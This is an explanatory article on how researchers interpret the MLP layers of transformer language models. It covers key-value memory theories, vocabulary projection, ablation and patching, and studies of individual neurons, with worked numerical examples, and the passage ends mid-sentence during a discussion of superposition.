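# Interpreting the MLP layers of transformer language models

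## What is an MLP layer, and how can its role be tested?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one place in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each place separately. MLP is short for multilayer perceptron, and many papers call these layers "feed-forward layers". In a standard transformer they hold about two thirds of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

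Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its output by studying its weights and internal activity. Early on, researchers in the field struggled to interpret MLP layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed several tiny models without MLP layers, partly because they had "much less success" with MLP layers than with attention. Researchers now have several methods for studying MLP layers, most of which build on the architecture and the three basic tools described below.

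### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets back a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In small models *d* is a few hundred, and in large ones it can run into the tens of thousands. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position: the running vector from which every layer reads and to which it adds its output. "Reading" here means multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and "writing" means adding a result to it. Ignoring normalisation, one attention layer and one MLP layer together do this at each position:

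$$\text{new stream} = \text{old stream} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the token's original vector plus everything added so far. Researchers can therefore examine what one layer, or one part of a layer, contributed. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix with one column per token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

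An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It can't use later positions, because the model has to predict them. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiplying matching entries and adding the results), rescales these dot products, and applies a softmax to turn them into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and writes a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position.

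An MLP layer can't read from other positions. The model applies it "to each position separately and identically" (Vaswani et al.), so earlier tokens can affect its output at a position only through information that attention has already brought there. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". At the position of "Peace", the residual stream starts out with information about "Peace" alone. An attention head copies "Nobel" across, and a neuron in the next MLP layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present.

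### The formula and a worked example

The standard MLP layer computes

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x + b)$$

Here *x* is the residual stream at one position, which modern models first rescale to a standard size. The layer multiplies *x* by the matrix W_in, adds a constant from *b* to each resulting number, and applies the activation function *f* to each number separately. It then multiplies by W_out to get a vector of length *d* again. The original transformer used ReLU as *f*, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It also added constants after multiplying by W_out, but many recent models use no constants in the layer.

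A neuron is one hidden unit of the layer. It has a row of W_in, its key vector, which determines what it reads from the stream, and a column of W_out, its value vector, which determines what it writes. The names go back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who interpreted the layer as a kind of memory. They have nothing to do with the keys and values inside an attention head. Written neuron by neuron, the layer's output is a weighted sum:

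$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where *k*, *v* and *a* stand for a neuron's key vector, value vector and activation.

This example uses three neurons to show the arithmetic, though real layers have thousands. The stream has two dimensions, the input is *x* = (2, 1), and *f* is ReLU.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key vector | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
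| Constant | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Value vector | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Contribution | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The contributions add up to (−1, 2). The layer adds that vector to the stream, which becomes (2, 1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 3). Neuron 2 contributes nothing, even though its value vector is the longest of the three, because ReLU has set its activation to zero.

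Without ReLU, neuron 2 would keep its reading of −1 and the layer's output would be (−5, 2). Worse, the three neurons would no longer do anything that a single matrix could not do. The algebra is short, and Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, sets it out before measuring how much of the nonlinearity trained models need:

$$W_{\text{out}}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b) = (W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}})\,x + W_{\text{out}}\,b$$

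The product of two matrices is another matrix. In the example, the product has rows (−5, 5) and (1, 1). Multiplying the input (2, 1) by this matrix and then adding the constant (0, −1) gives the expected output, (−5, 2). Adding a thousand neurons would change the matrix's entries but not its size.

The activation function also matters for interpretation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that without one, you could rotate the hidden coordinates, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get exactly the same output. There would be no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom, which is a reason to hope, though not a guarantee, that individual neurons are meaningful.

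In a standard transformer, only the MLP layers contain element-wise activation functions, but attention's softmax and the normalisation steps are also nonlinear. Layer normalisation, the classic version, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Ferrando and colleagues note that you can treat this as a linear map plus a constant only if you hold the divisor fixed, but the divisor changes with the input.

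The classic design has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so W_in and W_out contain 4*d*² weights each, or 8*d*² together. An attention layer has four matrices of *d*² weights each (for queries, keys, values and output), for a total of 4*d*². In the original transformer, with *d* = 512 and 2,048 neurons per layer, an MLP layer has about 2.1 million weights and an attention layer has about 1.05 million.

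### Gated layers and mixtures of experts

Most current models use a gated MLP, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, brought to transformers:

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\big(f(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) * (W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

The star means multiplying matching entries. Each neuron now takes two readings of the stream, passes one through *f*, and multiplies the result by the other to get its activation, so it has two reading vectors and one value vector. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the total at 8*d*². In matched training runs on a text-filling task, the prediction error (log-perplexity) was 1.677 with plain ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU, the gated version that has since become the most common. Shazeer offered no theory for the gain: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". *The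 Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers, still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

A gated neuron can subtract its value vector from the residual stream, which a plain ReLU neuron can never do. Suppose its gate reading is 3 and its other reading is −2. With ReLU as *f*, the activation is 3 × −2 = −6, so the neuron subtracts six times its value vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the ungated reading vector and the value vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The value vector alone therefore doesn't determine whether a gated neuron promotes or suppresses a token.

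Many large models also split the MLP layer into a mixture of experts, which are smaller MLPs. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts. Only the few with the highest scores run, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their outputs. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports 256 experts per layer for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. This design raises the MLP share of the weights far above two thirds. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with about 31.7 billion weights, of which 29.8 billion are in experts. Each token uses only about 1.8 billion of those expert weights.

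### Vocabulary projection

The small example can also introduce the tools. Suppose its vocabulary has two tokens, and the first number in the stream is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome". At the end of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the stream is (2, 1). The layer changes it to (1, 3), so the score for "Rome" is now 2 higher than the score for "Paris".

Vocabulary projection means multiplying an internal vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. Neuron 1's value vector, (0, 1), projects to "Rome". Neuron 2's, (4, 0), projects strongly to "Paris", and neuron 3's, (−1, 0), makes "Paris" less likely. In a real model the result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Geva and colleagues projected the value vectors of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and found one in layer 15 whose top token was "each" and one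 in layer 16 whose top token was "line". Applying the same multiplication to the residual stream partway through the model is called the logit lens.

The method needs no text when applied to weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying a neuron's projected value vector by its activation gives the neuron's direct contribution to the final scores, up to the rescaling in the last normalisation step. However, later layers also use the neuron's output, and the projection leaves out these indirect effects. For a neuron early in a deep model, they may be most of its effect.

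Early layers may also encode information in a form that the output matrix was never trained to decode. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that in BLOOM, an open language model, the top projected token in more than half of the earlier layers is often the input token. A refinement called the tuned lens reduces this mismatch by training a correction for each layer, but it doesn't make the method a causal test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoded tokens show at most what information someone could recover from a vector, and the model may not use that information.

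### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what the model uses, researchers change an activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. In ablation, they replace a component's contribution with zero or with its average over a collection of texts. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation with the one it had when the model ran on a different prompt.

The choice of replacement affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda pair the Colosseum prompt with "The Louvre is in". Suppose the stream for the Louvre prompt starts at (1, 2). The three neurons then have activations 2, 1 and 0, the stream ends at (5, 4), and "Paris" wins by 1. The table shows Rome's lead over Paris in the *Colosseum* run after each intervention on a single neuron. Without intervention, the lead is 2.

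| Replacement activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over the two prompts | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Value from the Louvre run | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Neuron 1 appears important and neuron 2 irrelevant under zero ablation, but patching and mean ablation give the opposite result. All three results are correct. Neuron 1 raises the score for "Rome" by the same amount whichever landmark the prompt names, so zeroing its activation lowers that score, but replacing it with the activation from the Louvre run changes nothing. Neuron 2's activation was already zero for the Colosseum, so zeroing it has no effect, but patching in its activation from the Louvre run is enough to flip the answer to "Paris". Researchers who report that a neuron "matters" for a fact therefore need to specify what they replaced its activation with.

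(The lead in the table is what the literature calls a logit difference. Rai and colleagues recommend it over the raw probability of the right answer, because a component that raises both candidates equally drops out.)

If ablating a component has a large effect on a behaviour, that is evidence that the model needs the component for that behaviour on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show what the component contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that the activations behind a factual answer also encode that the prompt is in English and is about a location, and losing any of this information could make the answer wrong. Replacing the activations may also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the effect is then weak evidence about what the component normally does. Averages are less likely to cause this problem than zeros, but they still can. For example, if a component's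 activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real activation falls. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random components of the same size as a control.

Small effects are also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model can compensate for the ablated component. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

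Patching gives more control because the experimenter chooses the one way the two prompts differ. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre, for example, changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form the same. Patching can be done in two directions, which can give different results. "Noising" copies activations from the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt, and tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activations. "Denoising" copies original activations into the altered run, and tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour.

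In the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, noising either the attention head or the neuron breaks the completion. In a run on random words, denoising the head alone doesn't restore the completion, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone does restore it, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything before it, including the attention head. This result therefore doesn't show that the neuron produces the completion alone. Similarly, if restoring a whole MLP layer's output recovers a fact, that output is sufficient at that point in the computation, but the fact may still depend on many earlier steps.

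If two components can each do the job alone, the pattern reverses: noising either one has no effect, and denoising either one works.

Patching cannot detect anything that the two prompts have in common, as the neuron 1 example showed, and its results cover only the kinds of prompt tested. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how patching a single direction inside an activation can also create the illusion that the model uses that direction. In the classic design, an MLP layer's hidden activations have 4*d* dimensions and W_out maps them to *d*, so at least 3*d* of those dimensions have no effect on the output. A direction among them can differ between two prompts even though the model makes no use of the difference. If researchers combine it with a direction that affects the output but normally stays constant, patching along the combination will change the answer by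 a route the model does not ordinarily take.

A single successful patch is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, replacing the original with a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find it.

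## Do MLP layers work as key-value memories?

The terms "key vector" and "value vector" imply that an MLP layer looks things up. Geva and colleagues argued in 2020 that it does, for two reasons. First, the formula for an MLP layer is almost the same as the formula for a memory network, an older design that searches a list of stored items. Second, their experiments on a trained model found neurons that respond to patterns people can recognise. The formulas are as similar as they claimed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, and the experiments support the claim about keys better than the claim about values.

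### From memory networks to MLP layers

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that answers questions about a short list of sentences, such as "Sam walks into the kitchen" and "Sam picks up an apple". The network converts each sentence into two vectors, one for matching and one for output, and converts the question into a query vector. It takes the dot product of the query with each matching vector, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and computes the weighted sum of the output vectors. It then adds this sum to the query and repeats the lookup with the result, much as each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream.

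*Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) lets the key and value vectors encode different things. For a database of film facts, the key encodes the subject and the relation ("Blade Runner", "directed by"), and the value encodes the object ("Ridley Scott"). This network answered 93.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for a memory network without separate keys and values. It has a memory in the literal sense, because someone wrote each fact into its own slot and you can look up which fact a slot holds.

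An MLP layer without constants computes nearly the same sum:

$$\text{memory network: } \sum_i \text{softmax}(Kx)_i\, v_i \qquad\qquad \text{MLP layer: } \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here *K* is the matrix whose rows are the keys. The only difference is that the softmax replaces the activation function *f*. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) made this change, which produced an attention layer whose keys and values are weights that are the same for every text. They moved these vectors into the ordinary attention layers, removed the MLP layers, and reported no loss of performance on language modelling.

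The missing softmax does matter, because a softmax makes the slots compete. Its proportions have to sum to one, so a strong match takes weight away from the others. Without it, a thousand neurons in an MLP layer can be active at once, or none. The slots' contents come from training, and the 2019 experiment gives little indication of what they are in an ordinary transformer. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key vector detects a pattern in the preceding text, and that the matching value vector encodes which tokens tend to come next.

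### What the keys detect

Geva and colleagues tested the first half of the conjecture on the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the previous section. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, 160 in all. They ran the model on every prefix of every sentence in its training set, WikiText-103, which has over 100 million tokens. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and labelled each pattern "shallow", such as a repeated word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

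The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. A neuron in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off partway through a time range ("from 7:00 pm Friday until"), and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

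A second test needed no human judgement. For each of 1,600 neurons, the researchers deleted one token from each of its top 50 prefixes. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers. You'd expect this if lower neurons mostly match the latest word and upper ones match patterns spread over more of the prefix.

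This is decent evidence that strong activations go with recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence that a neuron detects one particular thing. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Only one student labelled each neuron, and the study did not compare the keys with random directions. Texts with similar residual-stream vectors have similar dot products with any key, so random keys would probably have shown some shared patterns too.

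### What the values write

To test the second half of the conjecture, Geva and colleagues projected each neuron's value vector onto the vocabulary, took the top token, and compared it with the token that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. If a neuron responds most to "owing in large", for example, the top token for its value vector should be "part".

In layers 1 to 10 the two tokens almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose to about 3.5%. Chance agreement would be about 0.0004% with a vocabulary of roughly 270,000 tokens, so the upper neurons clearly carry some predictive information. But 3.5% is still a low rate for a theory in which each value holds the continuation of its key's pattern. (The test is strict, since it counts only exact matches on a single example, and the following token does tend to rank higher in the projections of later layers.)

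The researchers also picked the 100 value vectors whose projections were most concentrated on one token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 triggers. In one of the best cases, a neuron in layer 15 predicted "part", which followed 92% of its triggers. Another neuron predicted "jail", which followed two of its 50 triggers (4%).

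The researchers also tested how a layer combines its neurons. On 4,000 held-out prefixes, roughly 400 to 2,000 of a layer's 4,096 neurons (10% to 50%) were active at a time. The researchers projected the layer's total output onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was also the top token of any of its neurons. In every layer, it matched none of them in at least about 68% of cases, even though any of the 4,096 neurons could have matched. Where there was a match, the token was often a very common word such as "the", or the prefix was shorter than five tokens. The researchers suggest that individual neurons may "cache" very common patterns, while most predictions need a combination of neurons.

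The model also combined predictions across layers. When an MLP layer changed the top token in the residual stream, the new top token was usually a third token, a compromise between the old one and the one the layer's own output favoured. It was rarely the layer's own favoured token. Geva and colleagues guessed that the layer might be suppressing the old top token, which would let another candidate replace it.

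### Updates that promote groups of tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the idea that a value vector predicts one particular next token. They treated it as an update that raises or lowers the scores of many tokens together. Suppose a value vector projects to a score *s* for some token, and the neuron's activation is *a*. Adding the neuron's contribution to the residual stream then multiplies the token's probability, up to a rescaling that is the same for all tokens, by

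$$e^{\,a s}$$

With *s* = 0.5 and *a* = 3, the factor is about 4.5. The weights fix the scores, so the neuron always promotes the same tokens, and the input determines only how strongly.

Graduate students checked whether the tokens favoured by a value vector belong together. They examined the top 30 tokens of each of 160 value vectors from the same 16-layer model and 120 from the small version of GPT-2, a 12-layer OpenAI model, looking for concepts shared by at least four tokens. In GPT-2, for example, one vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom". This time the study included a control, random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted some concept.

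| Projected vectors | 16-layer model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single value vectors did much better than random ones, and the gap is wider than it looks, because in the 16-layer model the students found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random vectors. The third row leaves out groups of punctuation marks and very common words. Counting those raises the figures for whole outputs to 39.4% and 46%, so a layer's total output is partly readable, but much of the readable part is punctuation and very common words.

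The 2022 study also tested the veto idea. For each MLP update, the researchers took the ten neurons with the largest contributions and measured how they scored tokens that had just risen to first place and stayed there, and tokens that had just lost first place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the average score was 1.3 for the rising tokens and 0.1 for the displaced ones. Tokens therefore seem to lose first place mainly because others overtake them. The rising tokens' score partly reflects how they were selected, since a token that has just taken the lead must have gained on its rivals. The displaced tokens' near-zero score is more informative, although it ignores thousands of smaller contributions. The last few layers were an exception, where the leading token received some strongly negative scores. The researchers traced the extreme scores to under 2% of the value vectors, which promote either rare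 tokens or very common ones.

The most direct evidence came from steering. In under five minutes, the researchers found ten value vectors in GPT-2 that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and they fixed those neurons' activations at 3 while the model wrote. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Banning a list of words reduced it only to 46.9%. This causal test shows that the projections predict at least part of what these vectors do when someone raises their activations. However, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of neurons also mattered a great deal, since toxicity fell only to 52.7% when the researchers selected ten vectors by an automatic toxicity score.

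They also used the pattern of dominant neurons to predict when the 16-layer model's answer would no longer change, so that it could stop early. This skipped 20% of the layers and gave the same answer as the full model 94.1% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream did about as well.

### Why projection fails in early layers

The 2020 study found that value vectors in early layers had almost nothing to do with the next token, while the students in the 2022 study found concepts in value vectors at every depth. These findings can both be true, because a vector can favour a coherent group of tokens without favouring the one that comes next. For example, a neuron in layer 1 that responds to "substitutes" may add information about substitutes, which later layers use to predict the next token.

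Another possible cause is the mismatch between early layers and the output matrix, which Geva and colleagues suggested in 2020 as an explanation of their own results. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) summarises the tuned lens account, in which the middle layers use a rotated version of the final layer's coordinates.

This fits poorly with the memory theory. Geva and colleagues pointed out that if a model only looked up values and added them together, it would be more natural for all layers to share one set of coordinates. They suspected that the interplay between MLP and attention layers causes the coordinates to change between layers.

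### What does "memory" add to the algebra?

Perhaps very little. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is exactly equivalent to a key-value memory of its whole training history. Each training step adds a correction to the weight matrix, the product of an error signal *e* and the input *x* at that step. The trained layer therefore computes

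$$Wx = W_0\,x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

where *W*₀ is the starting matrix and *t* runs over the training examples. The stored inputs are the keys and the error signals are the values. This is true of the matrices in attention layers too, and of matrices in networks that have nothing to do with language. Nor is it the only way to write a given matrix as a memory. If "memory" means only that you can write the output as a sum of values weighted by how well their keys match, nearly everything in a neural network is a memory.

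The per-neuron reading is more specific, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so picks out one way of dividing up the layer. It still needs to make testable claims. One is that keys match recognisable patterns, which the 2020 experiment supports for strong activations. Another is that values hold what follows those patterns, which is true of a minority of neurons in the upper layers. A third is that each item has its own slot, which is the closest to how an ordinary memory works but has the least support.

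You can build an MLP layer with one slot per item. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs one with a neuron for every token in the vocabulary. Each neuron's key is the token's own vector, and its value encodes the log-probability of every possible next token. Log-probabilities are never positive, so this layer works entirely by suppression, unlike the trained models in the 2022 study. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses three neurons for each pair of subject and answer, so a thousand subjects and a hundred answers would take 300,000 neurons. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, too few even for one per token in its 50,257-token vocabulary.

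Trained layers don't look like this. If 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, then the average neuron is active on 10% to 50% of inputs. For WikiText-103, that means at least ten million prefixes, and the students saw 25 of them. On the rest, the neuron is one of several hundred contributing to the layer's output. Geva and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that value vectors might take on new meanings in combination, but defended studying single vectors as a first step, partly because the number of combinations is exponential.

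*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) also objects to the input side of the comparison. The "query" that an MLP layer receives mixes the token with whatever attention has brought in, so there is no fixed list of things to look up, and researchers have to infer the triggers from examples. The researchers trained new models, with up to a billion parameters, whose MLP layers read only the token's original vector. Each layer's output then depends only on the token, so you can compute it in advance and store it in a table. In these models, similar tokens, such as personal names or punctuation marks, activate similar neurons. An MLP layer can therefore be a literal lookup table, but only if it is cut off from context. The models performed worse than ordinary transformers until the researchers gave some of the MLP weights access to context again.

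Gated MLPs complicate the analogy further, because each neuron has two reading vectors and either could be the key. Jaiswal and colleagues treat the ungated vector as the key and the gate as a factor that strengthens or weakens it. This convention is reasonable, but the formula doesn't require it.

### One memory per neuron, or one per matrix?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat the MLP layer's whole W_out matrix as a single associative memory. The key is the full list of neuron activations for an input, and the value is the layer's full output. They note that this differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues.

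The three-neuron layer from the previous section shows the difference. On the per-neuron reading, the layer has three items: neuron 1 promotes "Rome", neuron 2 promotes "Paris", and neuron 3 suppresses "Paris". On the whole-matrix reading, the Colosseum prompt produces the key (2, 0, 1), for which the matrix returns the value (−1, 2), and the Louvre prompt produces the key (2, 1, 0), for which it returns (4, 2). The arithmetic is the same, but on the whole-matrix reading no single neuron holds the Colosseum's location, and both landmarks use neuron 1. This reading is consistent with hundreds of neurons being active at once, because a key is a pattern across many neurons.

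Overlap between keys has a price, however. The simplest way to store pairs in a matrix is to multiply each value by its key and add up the products. As *TANSAR* (2026) notes, retrieval is exact if the keys are at right angles to each other and have length one, and otherwise the stored items interfere, which is known as crosstalk. The dot product of the Colosseum key with itself is 5, and with the Louvre key it is 4. A matrix built this way would respond to the Colosseum key with

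$$5 \times (-1, 2) + 4 \times (4, 2) = (11, 18)$$

"Rome" still scores highest, but its lead is 7 instead of the 15 it would have been without the Louvre. Meng and colleagues instead model the matrix as the one that reproduces all the stored pairs with the least squared error, which reduces this interference. They use the same model to work out how to insert a new pair, the basis of a well-known method for editing facts.

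The whole-matrix reading fits distributed activity better, but it is also harder to refute. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that any linear operation can serve as a key-value store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies their editing method to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, so the reading is hardly specific to MLP layers. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues extend the reading to the whole MLP layer, gated or not. They prove that, given a large and varied enough set of example inputs, the layer's output for any new input is exactly a sum of its outputs for the examples, weighted by a measure of similarity. This is useful for analysing how much a layer can store, and they argue that models with one fact per neuron underestimate that capacity. But the theorem also holds for an MLP layer with random weights,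 so it can't show that a trained layer is a memory in any interesting sense.

Researchers use both readings today, for different purposes. Those who study neurons use the per-neuron reading. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from it to analyse how models do arithmetic, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each value vector as a candidate feature. The whole-matrix reading is the basis of much work on editing facts. Wang and Sato describe it as increasingly popular in theoretical work, where *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses it to study how training stores associations. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, call the two readings complementary and note that they coincide when neurons are sparse. (If each input activated a single neuron, that neuron would be the whole key.)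 Their software lets a user switch off one value vector, raise its activation to the highest in its layer, or rewrite the matrix to insert a new fact.

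## What do individual neurons respond to, and how are they described?

Geva and colleagues labelled 160 neurons in one model, using only the 25 strongest activations of each. Researchers have since examined far more neurons, on more text and in larger models, and found some with clear roles at every depth. These roles change with depth in a fairly regular way. But such neurons are a small minority. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and written descriptions of them tend to cover only part of what they do.

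### Early layers: tokens, positions and phrases

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero, and the researchers recorded only whether each neuron was active. In the first half of the network, many neurons were never active on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons made up more than 70% of some layers in the largest model. They may do nothing, or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

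Among the living neurons, the researchers looked for token detectors, which they defined as neurons that are active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens is present, with those tokens accounting for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. The largest model has 5,351 of them, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". This test gives stronger evidence than a list of top examples because it counts every activation in the sample.

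Over 80% of the token detectors have value vectors that point away from the tokens they detect. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues concluded that these neurons delete the current token from the residual stream to help turn the stream into a prediction of the next token. This is plausible, but the only evidence is vocabulary projection. The neurons may instead suppress these tokens because few words follow themselves, so lowering the score of "weather" after "weather" improves the prediction.

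Other neurons respond to a token's position. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model are each active only within certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text, and together they cover all 2,048 positions. The larger OPT models have no neurons that track position this exactly. Positional neurons don't fit the memory theory well, because their keys match no textual pattern and their values don't seem to encode a meaningful set of next tokens.

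Design choices can change these findings. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens as the other models' neurons do. It also applies normalisation after each layer, while the other models apply it before.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for meaningful neurons without deciding in advance what they should detect. They took five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons in different copies that were active on the same inputs. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation obtained with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron "universal" if the result was above 0.5, as it was for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons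 in the medium-sized model and 4.16% of neurons in the small one. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary, but the universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that ablating them significantly worsens predictions.

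| Universal neurons | What activates them | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | The position in the text | First three layers |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one, such as one with a comma | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Spread throughout |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the unigram neurons add useful information about a token that its embedding vector is too small to hold. The neurons would otherwise look redundant, since the residual stream already starts out as that vector.

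Early layers also join tokens into larger units. "Social security" means something that neither word means alone, and a tokeniser may split "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing to find neurons that respond to whole phrases. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, or just one. The paper tested over 100 properties in seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

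For each of 21 compound words, many single neurons distinguished the compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a wider sample of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One early neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant".

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

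The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons like this one is superposition, in which the model represents more features (directions that each stand for one property of the input) than it has neurons or dimensions, by letting these directions overlap. If a layer with a thousand neurons responds to ten thousand features, the average neuron has to respond to more than one.

A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Take two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 2 7B, and rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is now the first coordinate of the second direction, a vector of length one. Its 4,096 squared coordinates add up to one, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages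 1/4,096. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

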